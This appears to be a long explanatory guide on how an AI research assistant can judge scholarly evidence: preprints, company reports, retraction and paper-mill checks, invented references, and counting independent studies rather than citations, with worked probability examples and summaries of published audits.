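Preprint servers don't promise peer review, so these tests for broken promises don't apply to them. arXiv's moderators quickly check that a submission fits its subject area and is likely to interest researchers, according to *Volunteer Moderators*. SocArXiv, a social science server, states in its *Moderation Policy* that it does not thoroughly evaluate papers. Researchers have posted preprints about a disease they had made up.

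arXiv has become stricter. *Attention Authors (2025)* announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after peer review. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). These rules can keep out some careless work, but a paper with real references and a wrong result will still get through.

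An assistant that left out preprints would lose much of the literature on AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation (2026)* found that 41.9% of the citations to research articles in public comments on AI regulation were to preprints. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the others may still. Journals are also slow. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence (2026)* found that preprints appeared much closer to the release of the models they tested. A reviewed article may describe a model that its developer has since replaced several times.

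*AI-Augmented Research (2026)* gives a theoretical reason to include preprints. Suppose that an AI gives the wrong answer to a research question and a share s of all papers simply repeat it. The other papers are careful, and each finds the right answer with probability q. AI reviewers accept every paper that agrees with the AI but accept a dissenting one only with probability r. Most published papers will then be right only if

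s < 1 − 1/(q × (1 + r))

If q is 0.8 and reviewers accept half of the dissenting papers (r = 0.5), the literature can withstand up to 17% of its papers repeating the AI. Including every preprint in the summary raises r to 1 and the limit to 37.5%. This advantage would shrink if an open server attracted more papers that repeat the AI. The model also counts each paper as one vote, which an assistant should not do. It still illustrates that filtering out disagreement has a different effect from filtering out errors at random.

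*State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization (2026)*, a survey of AI tools for data visualisation, identified 78 arXiv papers but kept only three for its analysis. It labels those three as preprints in every citation. This is a sensible approach, and an assistant can follow it by reading preprints, judging each on its methods and telling the user which sources have not passed review.

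Authors' publication records can help decide which preprints to read first. *TopVenues (2026)* tested a filter that kept only preprints with at least one author who had previously published at one of four leading conferences. Of 5,185 computer security preprints from 2023, 330 later appeared at those conferences. The filter kept 1,872 preprints, including 298 of the 330, so only 16% of those it kept were later accepted. It predicts conference acceptance rather than whether a result is true, and it excludes good work by newcomers.

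### Company reports and forum posts

AI companies often publish research on their own websites and describe new models in system cards, which report a model's abilities, risks and test results. Other AI research appears on forums and blogs and never goes to a journal. An assistant should not treat these sources like predatory journals, because they aren't falsely presented as peer reviewed.

A company is usually the best source for what it did, such as which tests it ran and which safeguards it switched on. It is a weaker source for how good its model is, because it chose the tests and which results to publish, and it profits from favourable ones. A company that reports a fault in its own model deserves somewhat more trust on that point, though it may have left out worse faults. Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests, because the company has not released the model it tested or has changed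 it since.

An assistant should attribute a developer's claim ("the developer reports that …") and keep the model's name and the date, because a summary that omits the name turns a dated test result into a claim about all systems. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* describes an audit of more than 18,000 records that found frequent claims about "AI" in general when the evidence concerned one model.

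### Substitutes for peer review

Replication by an outside team is the strongest substitute for peer review, and it is better evidence than peer review because reviewers seldom repeat a study. It counts most when the outside team has no stake in the result and collects its own data. For a company's test of a model, the closest equivalent is a test of the same version by an outside evaluator.

Open data and code let outsiders look for errors, but a link to a repository doesn't show that anyone has looked. The assistant should check that the files exist and match the paper, and look for signs that someone else has run the code. For papers on language models, it should also check whether the researchers accounted for random variation between runs. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* reports an evaluation of 55 such papers in which 75% did not control for randomness and 61% left out the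 intermediate steps.

Criticism deserves weight when the critics give their names, show that they know the subject and address the method. Andrew Gelman's blog post on citations and replication was not peer reviewed, yet it corrected a misleading press release and drew useful objections from readers. A lack of criticism is harder to interpret, since most papers without critics have had few readers.

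A record of corrections shows that somebody acts on criticism. On a preprint server, the assistant can compare versions of a paper to see whether its conclusions changed. For journals, having no retractions can be a bad sign. Florath reports that only 46 of 1,511 journals on Beall's List had retracted anything by 2022, which more likely reflects a lack of checking than a lack of errors.

Florath's study of arXiv is a good test case because it is a preprint whose author works for a telecoms company and built the tool being evaluated. The code and the lists used are public, and Florath discloses the conflict of interest and reports many results that make the tool look worse. But Florath withheld the verdicts on individual references to protect their authors, so outsiders can't check a sample without rerunning the tool on lists that have since changed. An assistant could rely on the study for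 its main lesson, that the lists differ and names can be misleading, while treating 0.068% as a rough figure until someone else measures it.

### Poorer countries and new journals

Critics object, with good evidence, that judging venues punishes researchers in poorer countries. *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus* found only 9.32% of 418 African open-access journals in DOAJ. Florath warns that Aletheia-Probe will return "unknown" more often for legitimate journals in Portuguese, Arabic or Indonesian, because its sources favour English-language and Western publications. Classifiers can add to the bias. One pattern that Zhuang and colleagues' classifier associates with questionable journals, senior authors with a low h-index and many self-citations, also describes honest researchers in a small or poorly funded field.

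New journals have a similar problem. *Discriminating Between Legitimate and Predatory Open Access Journals* identified 55 open-access journals in emergency medicine and found that 25 were not in any index. It calls the lack of indexing highly suspicious but notes that some of the journals may be new, and it judged two of the 25 legitimate after looking at their websites.

*Journal indexation and predatory publishing*, an article from Malaysia, argues that deceptive practices define a predatory journal, wherever it is based and however it charges. A journal that invents editors or falsely claims to be in Scopus deceives its authors first. Many of them work in poorer countries, so ignoring such journals would not help them. The article also warns that AI can now produce a polished website for a fake journal. Poor English and crude design, which used to count against honest journals with little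 money, are therefore no longer useful signs of a predatory one.

This reply works only if an assistant looks for deception itself and doesn't rely on prestige or index membership instead. Checking the ISSN Portal is fairer than checking DOAJ, since about 74% of the African journals were on the portal, far more than were in DOAJ. Any journal can also explain how it reviews papers, and Wicherts (2016), in *Peer Review Quality and Transparency of the Peer-Review Process*, found this informative. In a survey of 231 authors who had published in 92 subscription journals, those who rated a journal as more open about its process also rated its reviews as better. Openness was unrelated to the journal's impact factor.

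The assistant should also distinguish unknown journals from suspect ones when it ranks papers. If it lowers the rank of every paper from an unknown journal, it may never read the methods of a sound blood pressure trial from Nairobi. Reading the methods takes longer than looking up the journal, but a trial that reports how it assigned its patients and shares its data can then count for as much as one from a famous journal.

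## Checking a paper for retraction, mass production and invented references

Good journals also publish bad papers, and some faults are discovered only years later. Before an assistant relies on the supplement trial, it should check whether the publisher has retracted it, whether it looks like the work of a paper mill, and whether the studies it cites exist.

### Where databases record retractions

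A retraction is a publisher's formal withdrawal of a paper from the record. The publisher posts a notice and usually marks the paper on its website. The news site Retraction Watch collects these notices, with the reasons for them, in a database that Crossref distributes for free. The database had 64,457 entries in June 2025, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*.

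Scopus also marks retracted papers but does not record the reasons. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) combined the two sources and found that one paper could appear under two DOIs, because some journals publish the retraction as a separate document. Titles also differed, for instance when a database had garbled a Greek letter. An assistant should therefore search by both DOI and title.

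An entry does not always mean that a paper was simply retracted. Among 219 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, Thelwall and colleagues found 144 with retraction notices and 9 that publishers had withdrawn. Journals had retracted and replaced another 26, updated or corrected 12, and attached an expression of concern (a warning short of retraction) to 16. Another 11 had received only unofficial criticism, and a journal had retracted and then reinstated one.

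How much a retraction undermines a finding depends on the reason for it. The most common reasons are plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, fraud and honest mistakes. Fraud or a serious mistake removes the support for a result. But if a journal retracted the supplement trial for duplicate publication, the result stands and the assistant should cite the other version. A trial that broke consent rules may still have accurate measurements, and whoever builds or uses the assistant has to decide whether to accept them.

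### How the warning gets lost

In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay compared tools that search the literature and write answers from what they find. He asked them about two retracted papers from 2020. One, on mentorship in science, had drawn wide criticism. Elicit, Ai2 Scholar QA and several deep research agents reported its retraction. Scite Assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised it without a warning, and Scopus AI left it out.

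The second retraction had received almost no attention. Ai2 Scholar QA missed it, probably because it had detected the first one through papers that criticised the study. Undermind had missed the first retraction but caught the second, because this time the title in its record included the word "RETRACTED". The agents from OpenAI and Google found a Retraction Watch post on the open web. Elicit never returned the paper, and SciSpace and Scite Assistant did so only after Tay forced them to. He suspects that some tools rank retracted papers very low.

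These were single trials of products that have since changed, but they show two separate faults. A tool may have an outdated record, or it may have the correct retraction status but not pass it to the model that writes the answer. Scite's ordinary search labelled the mentorship paper as retracted, while its assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction.

Tools can also miss retractions when a user uploads a file, because a PDF downloaded before the retraction contains no warning. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM gave no warning even when Tay uploaded a copy with "RETRACTED" printed across the page. He recommends that tools extract the DOI from an uploaded file and look it up.

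### How AI tools handle retracted papers

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer, Hammer and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison. They tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five recent cases. Thirteen were medical, though not all were clinical trials. Between June and September 2025, they asked each tool five questions about each paper, and asked every question twice. The first two questions asked for an overview of the paper's topic and for relevant articles, the third asked for a summary of the paper, and the last two asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

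| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers included in overviews without a warning | Answers whose rating changed when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 (20%) | 7% |
| Claude | 7 (47%) | 6 (40%) | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 (40%) | 3 (20%) | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 (40%) | 3 (20%) | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 (33%) | 6 (40%) | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 (27%) | 2 (13%) | 11% |
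| SciSpace | 0 | 8 (53%) | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 (40%) | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 (40%) | 25% |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones made for research. The team reported OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, separately because it covers only medical literature. It did well at overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers.

The overview figures overstate how well the tools did, because a tool that failed to find a retracted paper was counted as handling it correctly. The scoring for all five answers was strict, since one mistake failed the whole set and calling a paper "heavily criticized" was not enough to pass. With only 15 papers, the difference between eight and six means little. The gap between the general tools and the research tools is harder to explain by chance.

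Thelwall and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or otherwise problematic papers and asked it to rate the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 papers received fairly high scores. The researchers also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two-thirds of its answers affirmed the claim. The model could not search and was not asked about retractions, so the results show how it responds by default.

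Asking a chatbot whether a paper has been retracted is unreliable. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 works. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who heads the site's ranking of researchers by number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of these. They also wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of his valid papers, but only about 4.5% of papers by other people called J. Boldt. This gap suggests that their answers were based partly on his reputation.

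A tool that rarely cites retracted papers may still invent references. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three models which study had reached each one. GPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned a retraction in 46. For Grok 3, the figures were 69 and 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper but invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

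All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and no comparable test of late-2026 models seems to have appeared. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, tested more recent models, but on finding studies, which is a different skill from noticing retractions. Across 20 medical questions that expert reviews had answered, GPT-5.5 found 63% of the studies in those reviews, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17%.

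In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper retracted in April 2017 and did not mention the retraction. Nineteen of the paper's 94 citations came after that date. One answer is not enough to estimate an error rate. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes a score for measuring citations of retracted papers. Until an assistant has passed a test of this kind, it should look up each paper's retraction status in a database and add it to the text that the model reads.

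### Signs of mass production

Most paper-mill papers carry no retraction notice, so an assistant may have to look for signs of mass production in the papers themselves. One sign is odd synonyms for standard technical terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which are produced by software that disguises copied text. Integrity researchers call these "tortured phrases" and search for them. Another sign is a reused template, in which whole sentences and figure legends stay the same across papers while the name of the gene or cancer changes.

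Other signs take more expertise to spot. Two papers may present the same image as the result of different experiments, or a DNA sequence may not match the gene the paper names. Honest laboratories make such mistakes too, for example by copying a wrong sequence from an earlier paper. Several unrelated signs in one paper are therefore much stronger evidence than a single sign.

In the cancer study, researchers used the templates to screen a whole field. They trained a language model, BERT, on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model scores each sentence and averages the scores. On held-out papers from the Retraction Watch data, it correctly identified 87% of the paper-mill papers and 96% of the genuine ones. On a separate set compiled by image experts, the figures were 87% and 99%.

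The team then applied the model to 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.9%). The flagged share rose from about 1% of each year's papers in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. Among papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022.

The researchers estimate that about 30% of the flags are false if 10% of cancer papers come from mills, assuming the lower of the two specificities. If only 3% come from mills, an earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole, the same error rates would make about 62% of the flags false. The 9.9% implies that between 7% and 10% of cancer papers come from mills, if the error rates from the two tests hold for the whole literature.

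The test results may not hold for other papers, because most of the genuine papers tested came from Nordic countries, Taiwan or four leading journals, and few were by Chinese authors. The model flagged 36% of all cancer papers from Chinese institutions. The researchers argue that it does not simply penalise Chinese writing, because 90% of the paper-mill papers it missed had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all test papers. But about half of the test papers were genuine, and few of those were Chinese, so Chinese authors must have written roughly nine in ten of the paper-mill papers. The 90% figure is therefore about what we would expect if the model missed Chinese and other paper-mill papers at the same rate. The tests cannot rule out a bias against genuine Chinese papers.

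An assistant could not use this model on the supplement trial, because the researchers left out clinical trials and reviews, which they expect to follow different templates. Three journals use the model to screen submitted cancer papers, but their editors never reject a manuscript on the model's result alone.

### How many references are invented

A paper can contain invented references, which describe works that do not exist, even when its authors had real sources. *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault Is It?"), a Chinese news article by 李 and 梅 (2026), describes a commentary that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the output. Most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases.

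The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The team searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then searched Google Scholar for those still unmatched. Some titles always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team used the share of unmatched titles from before AI writing tools became common as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

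By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative because they looked only for titles that don't exist. Most affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones.

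Peer review removed few invented references in one study, which followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. Of the invented references, 85.3% were still there. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent meeting.

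*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports a much smaller number. The team checked 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, from papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its identifier, a language model removed mismatches that were only formatting errors, and the system searched four databases for the remaining references. It classed 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample and found 91% of the system's classifications correct. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

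The Lancet audit by Topaz and colleagues probably missed most invented references. It excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and invented works normally don't have one. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet audit found in three years. Their estimate is weakened by attributing the whole rise in unmatched titles to AI. Both audits found a steep increase from mid-2024, which is better established than either total.

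A faulty audit can also produce a false alarm. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on AI matched no existing work. In November he corrected this in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). His software had garbled many of the references when extracting them from PDFs. When he used the papers' source files, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Subtracting a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did, protects against such errors only if they stay constant over time.

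Nine of the 13 invented references combined parts of real works, which İlter calls chimeric references. One cited a real paper, Self-Refine, with its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and an altered title. Checking only that the number exists would not catch this. His first automated pass marked 49 references as probably invented, but only five of them were, and it missed the other eight.

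### From invented reference to apparent evidence

Suppose a model invents a 2023 trial in which the supplement lowered blood pressure, and an author cites it without checking. Google Scholar may then create an entry for the trial from that reference alone. A second author copies the reference, and the entry shows two citations. An assistant that searches for the title now finds an entry and two papers that describe the invented result.

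Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. They counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their method would miss an invented reference once enough authors had copied it. Invented references can also look respectable, because those that named real researchers tended to name prominent ones, who had 58% more citations than the researchers in comparable real references.

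Invented references are most worrying in reviews, because readers rely on reviews to summarise many studies. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the fabrication rate in the Lancet audit was 57% higher for reviews than for other papers. In September 2026, the journal *Cureus* retracted a systematic review of small language models in healthcare. The notice, *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), reports that 25 of the 35 studies the review claimed to include matched no identifiable source. The authors confirmed this but wanted to correct the review instead. An assistant that relied on the review would have told its user that 35 studies supported the conclusions.

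Newer models may invent fewer references. A late-November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that invented references "may be a thing of the past". But earlier ones remain in published papers. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one member of the team works. Some of the fabricated references had already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews.

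Papers by invented authors are harder to detect than invented references, because the papers exist. Language models tend to reuse certain names for made-up experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Maiberg (2026) reports in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that researchers found 1,655 records by such authors on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can obtain a DOI. These records listed nonexistent journals and false publication dates. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar also index work under these names without verifying it. Real people have these names too, so an assistant should check whether the journal exists, whether the publication date precedes the upload, and whether the author has a traceable institution or earlier work.

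### The order of the checks and their cost

It makes sense to run the cheap and decisive checks first. The times below are rough estimates for one paper.

| Order | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the paper exist, and do its title, authors, date and DOI belong together? | A few free database queries, taking seconds |
| 2 | Has the publisher retracted or corrected it, or expressed concern? | Free lookups by DOI and title, taking seconds, plus a few minutes to read any notice |
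| 3 | Do the references behind the claim exist, and do their details match? | Seconds for each reference, plus minutes for each one that does not match |
| 4 | Does the paper show signs of mass production? | Seconds to search for known odd phrases, but hours of expert work on images and data |

The assistant should first check that the paper exists, because a database cannot list a retraction for a paper that was never written. It should then check for a retraction. If the paper was retracted for fraud, the assistant can drop it and skip the remaining checks. If the journal has replaced the paper, the assistant should start again with the new version.

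To find invented references, the assistant can test the whole reference list automatically and read only the doubtful entries. İlter had to review 326 of 9,281 references, or between six and seven per paper, and needed wider searches for only 46 of them. The assistant should compare authors as well as titles, and open any work that the answer depends on. It should not accept a reference merely because other papers cite it.

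The fourth check is worth doing in full only for papers that could change the answer. If the supplement trial is the main evidence, the assistant should recommend that someone with the right expertise examine its data. For a paper that supports a minor point, a search for odd phrases is enough.

A clean result means less for a recent paper, because retractions take time. The *PNAS* commentary stood for nine months with references that a few searches would have exposed. An assistant that saves its results should therefore repeat the second check whenever it uses a paper again.

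## Working out how many independent studies support a claim

Once an assistant has discarded retracted and invented papers, it has to find out how many separate studies the remaining ones describe. The team behind a trial of a blood pressure supplement may publish a main report, a safety analysis and a five-year follow-up, and reviews may repeat the result for decades. The later publications add to the number of papers and citations, but none reports a test of the supplement on new patients, so the assistant should count studies rather than papers or citations.

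### How one medical belief gained its support

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced the citations behind a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. At least 200 articles had called this likely or established.

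Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 with statements about the claim, supported by 675 citations. He noted whether each paper contained relevant patient data, reviewed other work, or described an animal or cell model, and whether each citation supported or criticised the claim. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers. Greenberg then used a ranking method like those web search engines use to find the ten most authoritative papers.

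All ten papers supported the claim, but only four contained data from patients' muscle. Those four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four gave good figures for how many fibres were affected, and their chemical tests could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from.

Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands. Two more, from the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers, showed that two of the molecules in question also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

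Reviews did the most to spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, or chains of citations leading from one paper to another, and found 220,553 that supported the claim and 28 that criticised it. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths, compared with 8% for four randomly chosen papers. The number of paths can grow quickly without any new evidence. If a review cites four data papers and 50 later papers cite the review, there are 200 paths from the later papers to the data.

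Greenberg named the distortions he found:

| Distortion | What authors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | Papers on animal and cell models cited the four supportive papers 31 times and the six critical ones once |
| Amplification | Support the claim by citing papers without data on it | Four reviews lay on 95% of the paths |
| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, although three of its five patients had none of the protein |
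| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | Deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that come first |
| Dead-end citation | Cite a paper that does not address the point | 9 of 37 citations about the timing of the deposits |
| Back-door invention | Present abstracts as full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

He also describes title invention, in which a paper's title announces experimental results that the paper does not contain.

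Authors can spread a claim this way without belonging to a citation ring. Many may not have known about the critical data, because no review mentioned it. Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the available critical papers, and five of the six critical papers became authorities.

His study did not test whether the claim is true. It also cannot show how common the problem is, because it covers only one belief, which he chose for its medical importance. Some of his classifications are open to dispute, and he acknowledges that a reader might count protein in a "few fibres" as confirmation. But the main contrast does not depend on such details. Someone counting citations would find 636 in favour and 21 against, while the most authoritative supporting data came from one laboratory and the contrary data came partly from three others.

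### When another source adds evidence

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) explains why repeating a claim can add no evidence for it. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. Similarly, a rumour does not become more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

Goldman puts this in terms of likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares how probable some evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. For a source X that supports the claim, the ratio is

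P(X supports the claim, if it is true) / P(X supports the claim, if it is false)

When a second source Y also supports the claim, the listener should multiply this ratio by

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 for a reviewer who repeats 80% of X's true claims and 80% of X's false ones, since 0.8/0.8 = 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. It can do this by running its own experiment, or by examining X's reasons carefully enough to reject a bad one.

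Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the general principle is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey points out that people who rely on a source often check it first, so their agreement is still some evidence. Barnett accepts this point in *Belief Dependence* but defends a version of the principle in which a second opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the first.

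One of Barnett's examples shows how much checking can add. Beth answers five out of six logic problems correctly, so her answer alone is about 83% likely to be right. Chad copies her answers but finds and corrects half of her mistakes. If he never spoils a correct answer, they agree on the right answer in 10 of every 12 problems and on a wrong one in 1 of every 12, so an answer they agree on is about 91% likely to be right. If Chad had worked independently and been as accurate as Beth, that figure would have been about 96%.

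Goldman's ratio gives the same result. Chad agrees with every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so the ratio is 1/0.5, or 2. Checking therefore adds evidence to the extent that it could have exposed an error. For example, a second team that reanalyses data from a blood pressure trial may catch an arithmetic mistake but not a faulty monitor.

Sources can also depend on each other without any contact. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by the same method, which is right 90% of the time, and who all apply it correctly. They all reach the same verdict about a given chicken, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's verdict. Trials by unconnected teams have a similar problem if they all use the same faulty monitor. Conversely, if two sources have different weaknesses and rarely make the same mistake, their agreement can be stronger evidence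 than that of two ordinary independent sources.

Dellsén proves a more general result in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*. If two groups of experts are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true, and their members are individually equally likely to accept it, then agreement is better evidence from the group whose members depend less on one another.

### How much partly dependent sources are worth

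For numerical estimates, such as the average fall in blood pressure, a simple formula gives the value of partly dependent sources. If k sources have errors with the same spread, and the errors of every pair have correlation r, the sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent ones. Independent errors partly cancel when someone averages the estimates, so the variance of the average is 1/k of the variance of a single estimate. Shared errors do not cancel. With correlation r, the variance of the average is [1 + (k − 1) × r]/k of the variance of a single estimate, and the formula is the inverse of this fraction.

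*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the formula to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Clemen and Winkler chose this case because the mathematics is manageable, and they expected it to be a reasonable approximation in practice.

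| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 sources | Worth of 12 sources | Limit for any number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Twelve sources with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.25. Three sources with a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than twelve with a correlation of 0.5. An assistant that has found several similar trials from one laboratory should therefore search for a trial by another team with different equipment before looking for more from the same laboratory.

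The correlation is hard to estimate from a few published papers, and the spread of errors differs between trials of different sizes. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how quickly extra sources lose value than for calculating an exact number of studies.

### Six reports from two sources

Many papers report only whether a treatment works, and an assistant can use likelihood ratios directly for these. Suppose six papers report that a supplement lowers blood pressure, and each has a 65% chance of being right whether or not the supplement works. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Before reading them, the assistant considers the claim equally likely to be true or false, so it starts from odds of 1 to 1.

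If the six reports are independent given the truth, the assistant multiplies the odds by 1.86 six times, which gives about 41 to 1, or a probability of 97.6%. If the reports are copies of two independent sources, it should multiply only twice, which gives about 3.4 to 1, or 77.5%. Counting the copies as separate evidence reduces the apparent chance of error from more than one in five to about one in 40.

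Real reports often fall between these two cases. Shao and colleagues calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is 65% reliable but they do not always make the same errors. From their weights, we can work out the probability for two such sources, or six agreeing reports in all:

| Correlation between reports from the same source | Worth of each source's three reports | Probability that the claim is true |
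|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 77.5% |

The formula for normal errors would give slightly higher values in the middle rows (1.88 and 1.36) because it is meant for numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no reports.

Double counting matters even more when the sources disagree. Suppose five of the six reports are copies of one trial that found an effect, and the sixth is an equally reliable independent trial that found none. Counting every report as a separate trial gives a 92% probability that the supplement works, while counting each trial once gives 50%.

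The 65% is only an illustration. A large, careful trial deserves a higher figure than a small one, so an assistant should not give every study the same weight, even if it has counted them correctly.

### Tracing papers back to studies

The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to systematic reviews of health research, treats the study as the unit of interest. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, explain that reviewers following it should link multiple reports of one study and keep the useful information from each.

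Krishna and colleagues use the example of erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine. The main report of the STRIVE trial (NCT02456740) and a later analysis have different titles and publication dates, but both come from that trial. A third paper reports a separate trial, ARISE (NCT02483585). The three papers therefore have two study lineages, which are the trials, datasets or experiments that papers derive from. Treating the later STRIVE analysis as independent confirmation is over-crediting, which language models can do even when they can identify the shared trial.

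An assistant can trace a claim in five steps:

1. Write down the exact claim, including the patients, treatment and outcome. Then sort the supporting papers into those with new data on the claim and those without, such as reviews and commentaries.
2. Follow each citation for the claim until it reaches a paper that reports its own data. Open every paper along the way and check that it supports the statement attached to it.
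3. Link the reports that come from the same study, starting with trial registration numbers. If there are none, compare dataset names, hospitals, recruitment dates, numbers of participants and authors.
4. Count each group of linked reports as one study, but keep any new outcome, longer follow-up or correction that a later report adds.
5. Note what the separate studies still share, such as a laboratory, a funder or a method of measurement.

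The second step is slow because someone has to compare each statement with the paper it cites. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* describes misquotations as hard for people to detect. A citation to the original study does not prove that the author read it. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* describes authors who learn of a study from another paper but cite only the original. If several papers repeat the same misquotation, their authors may have copied it from one another.

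Software can help with the third step. Krishna and colleagues mention Aggregator, a tool that uses PubMed's records to group articles that probably report the same registered trial. Shared authors are a weaker clue than a shared registration number, because one team may run several trials. Unconnected teams also often analyse the same public dataset, so different authors do not guarantee separate studies.

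Suppose an assistant traces the dozen supplement papers and finds the following:

| Papers | What they contain | Separate studies added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Main report, follow-up, safety report and subgroup analysis from trial A | 1 |
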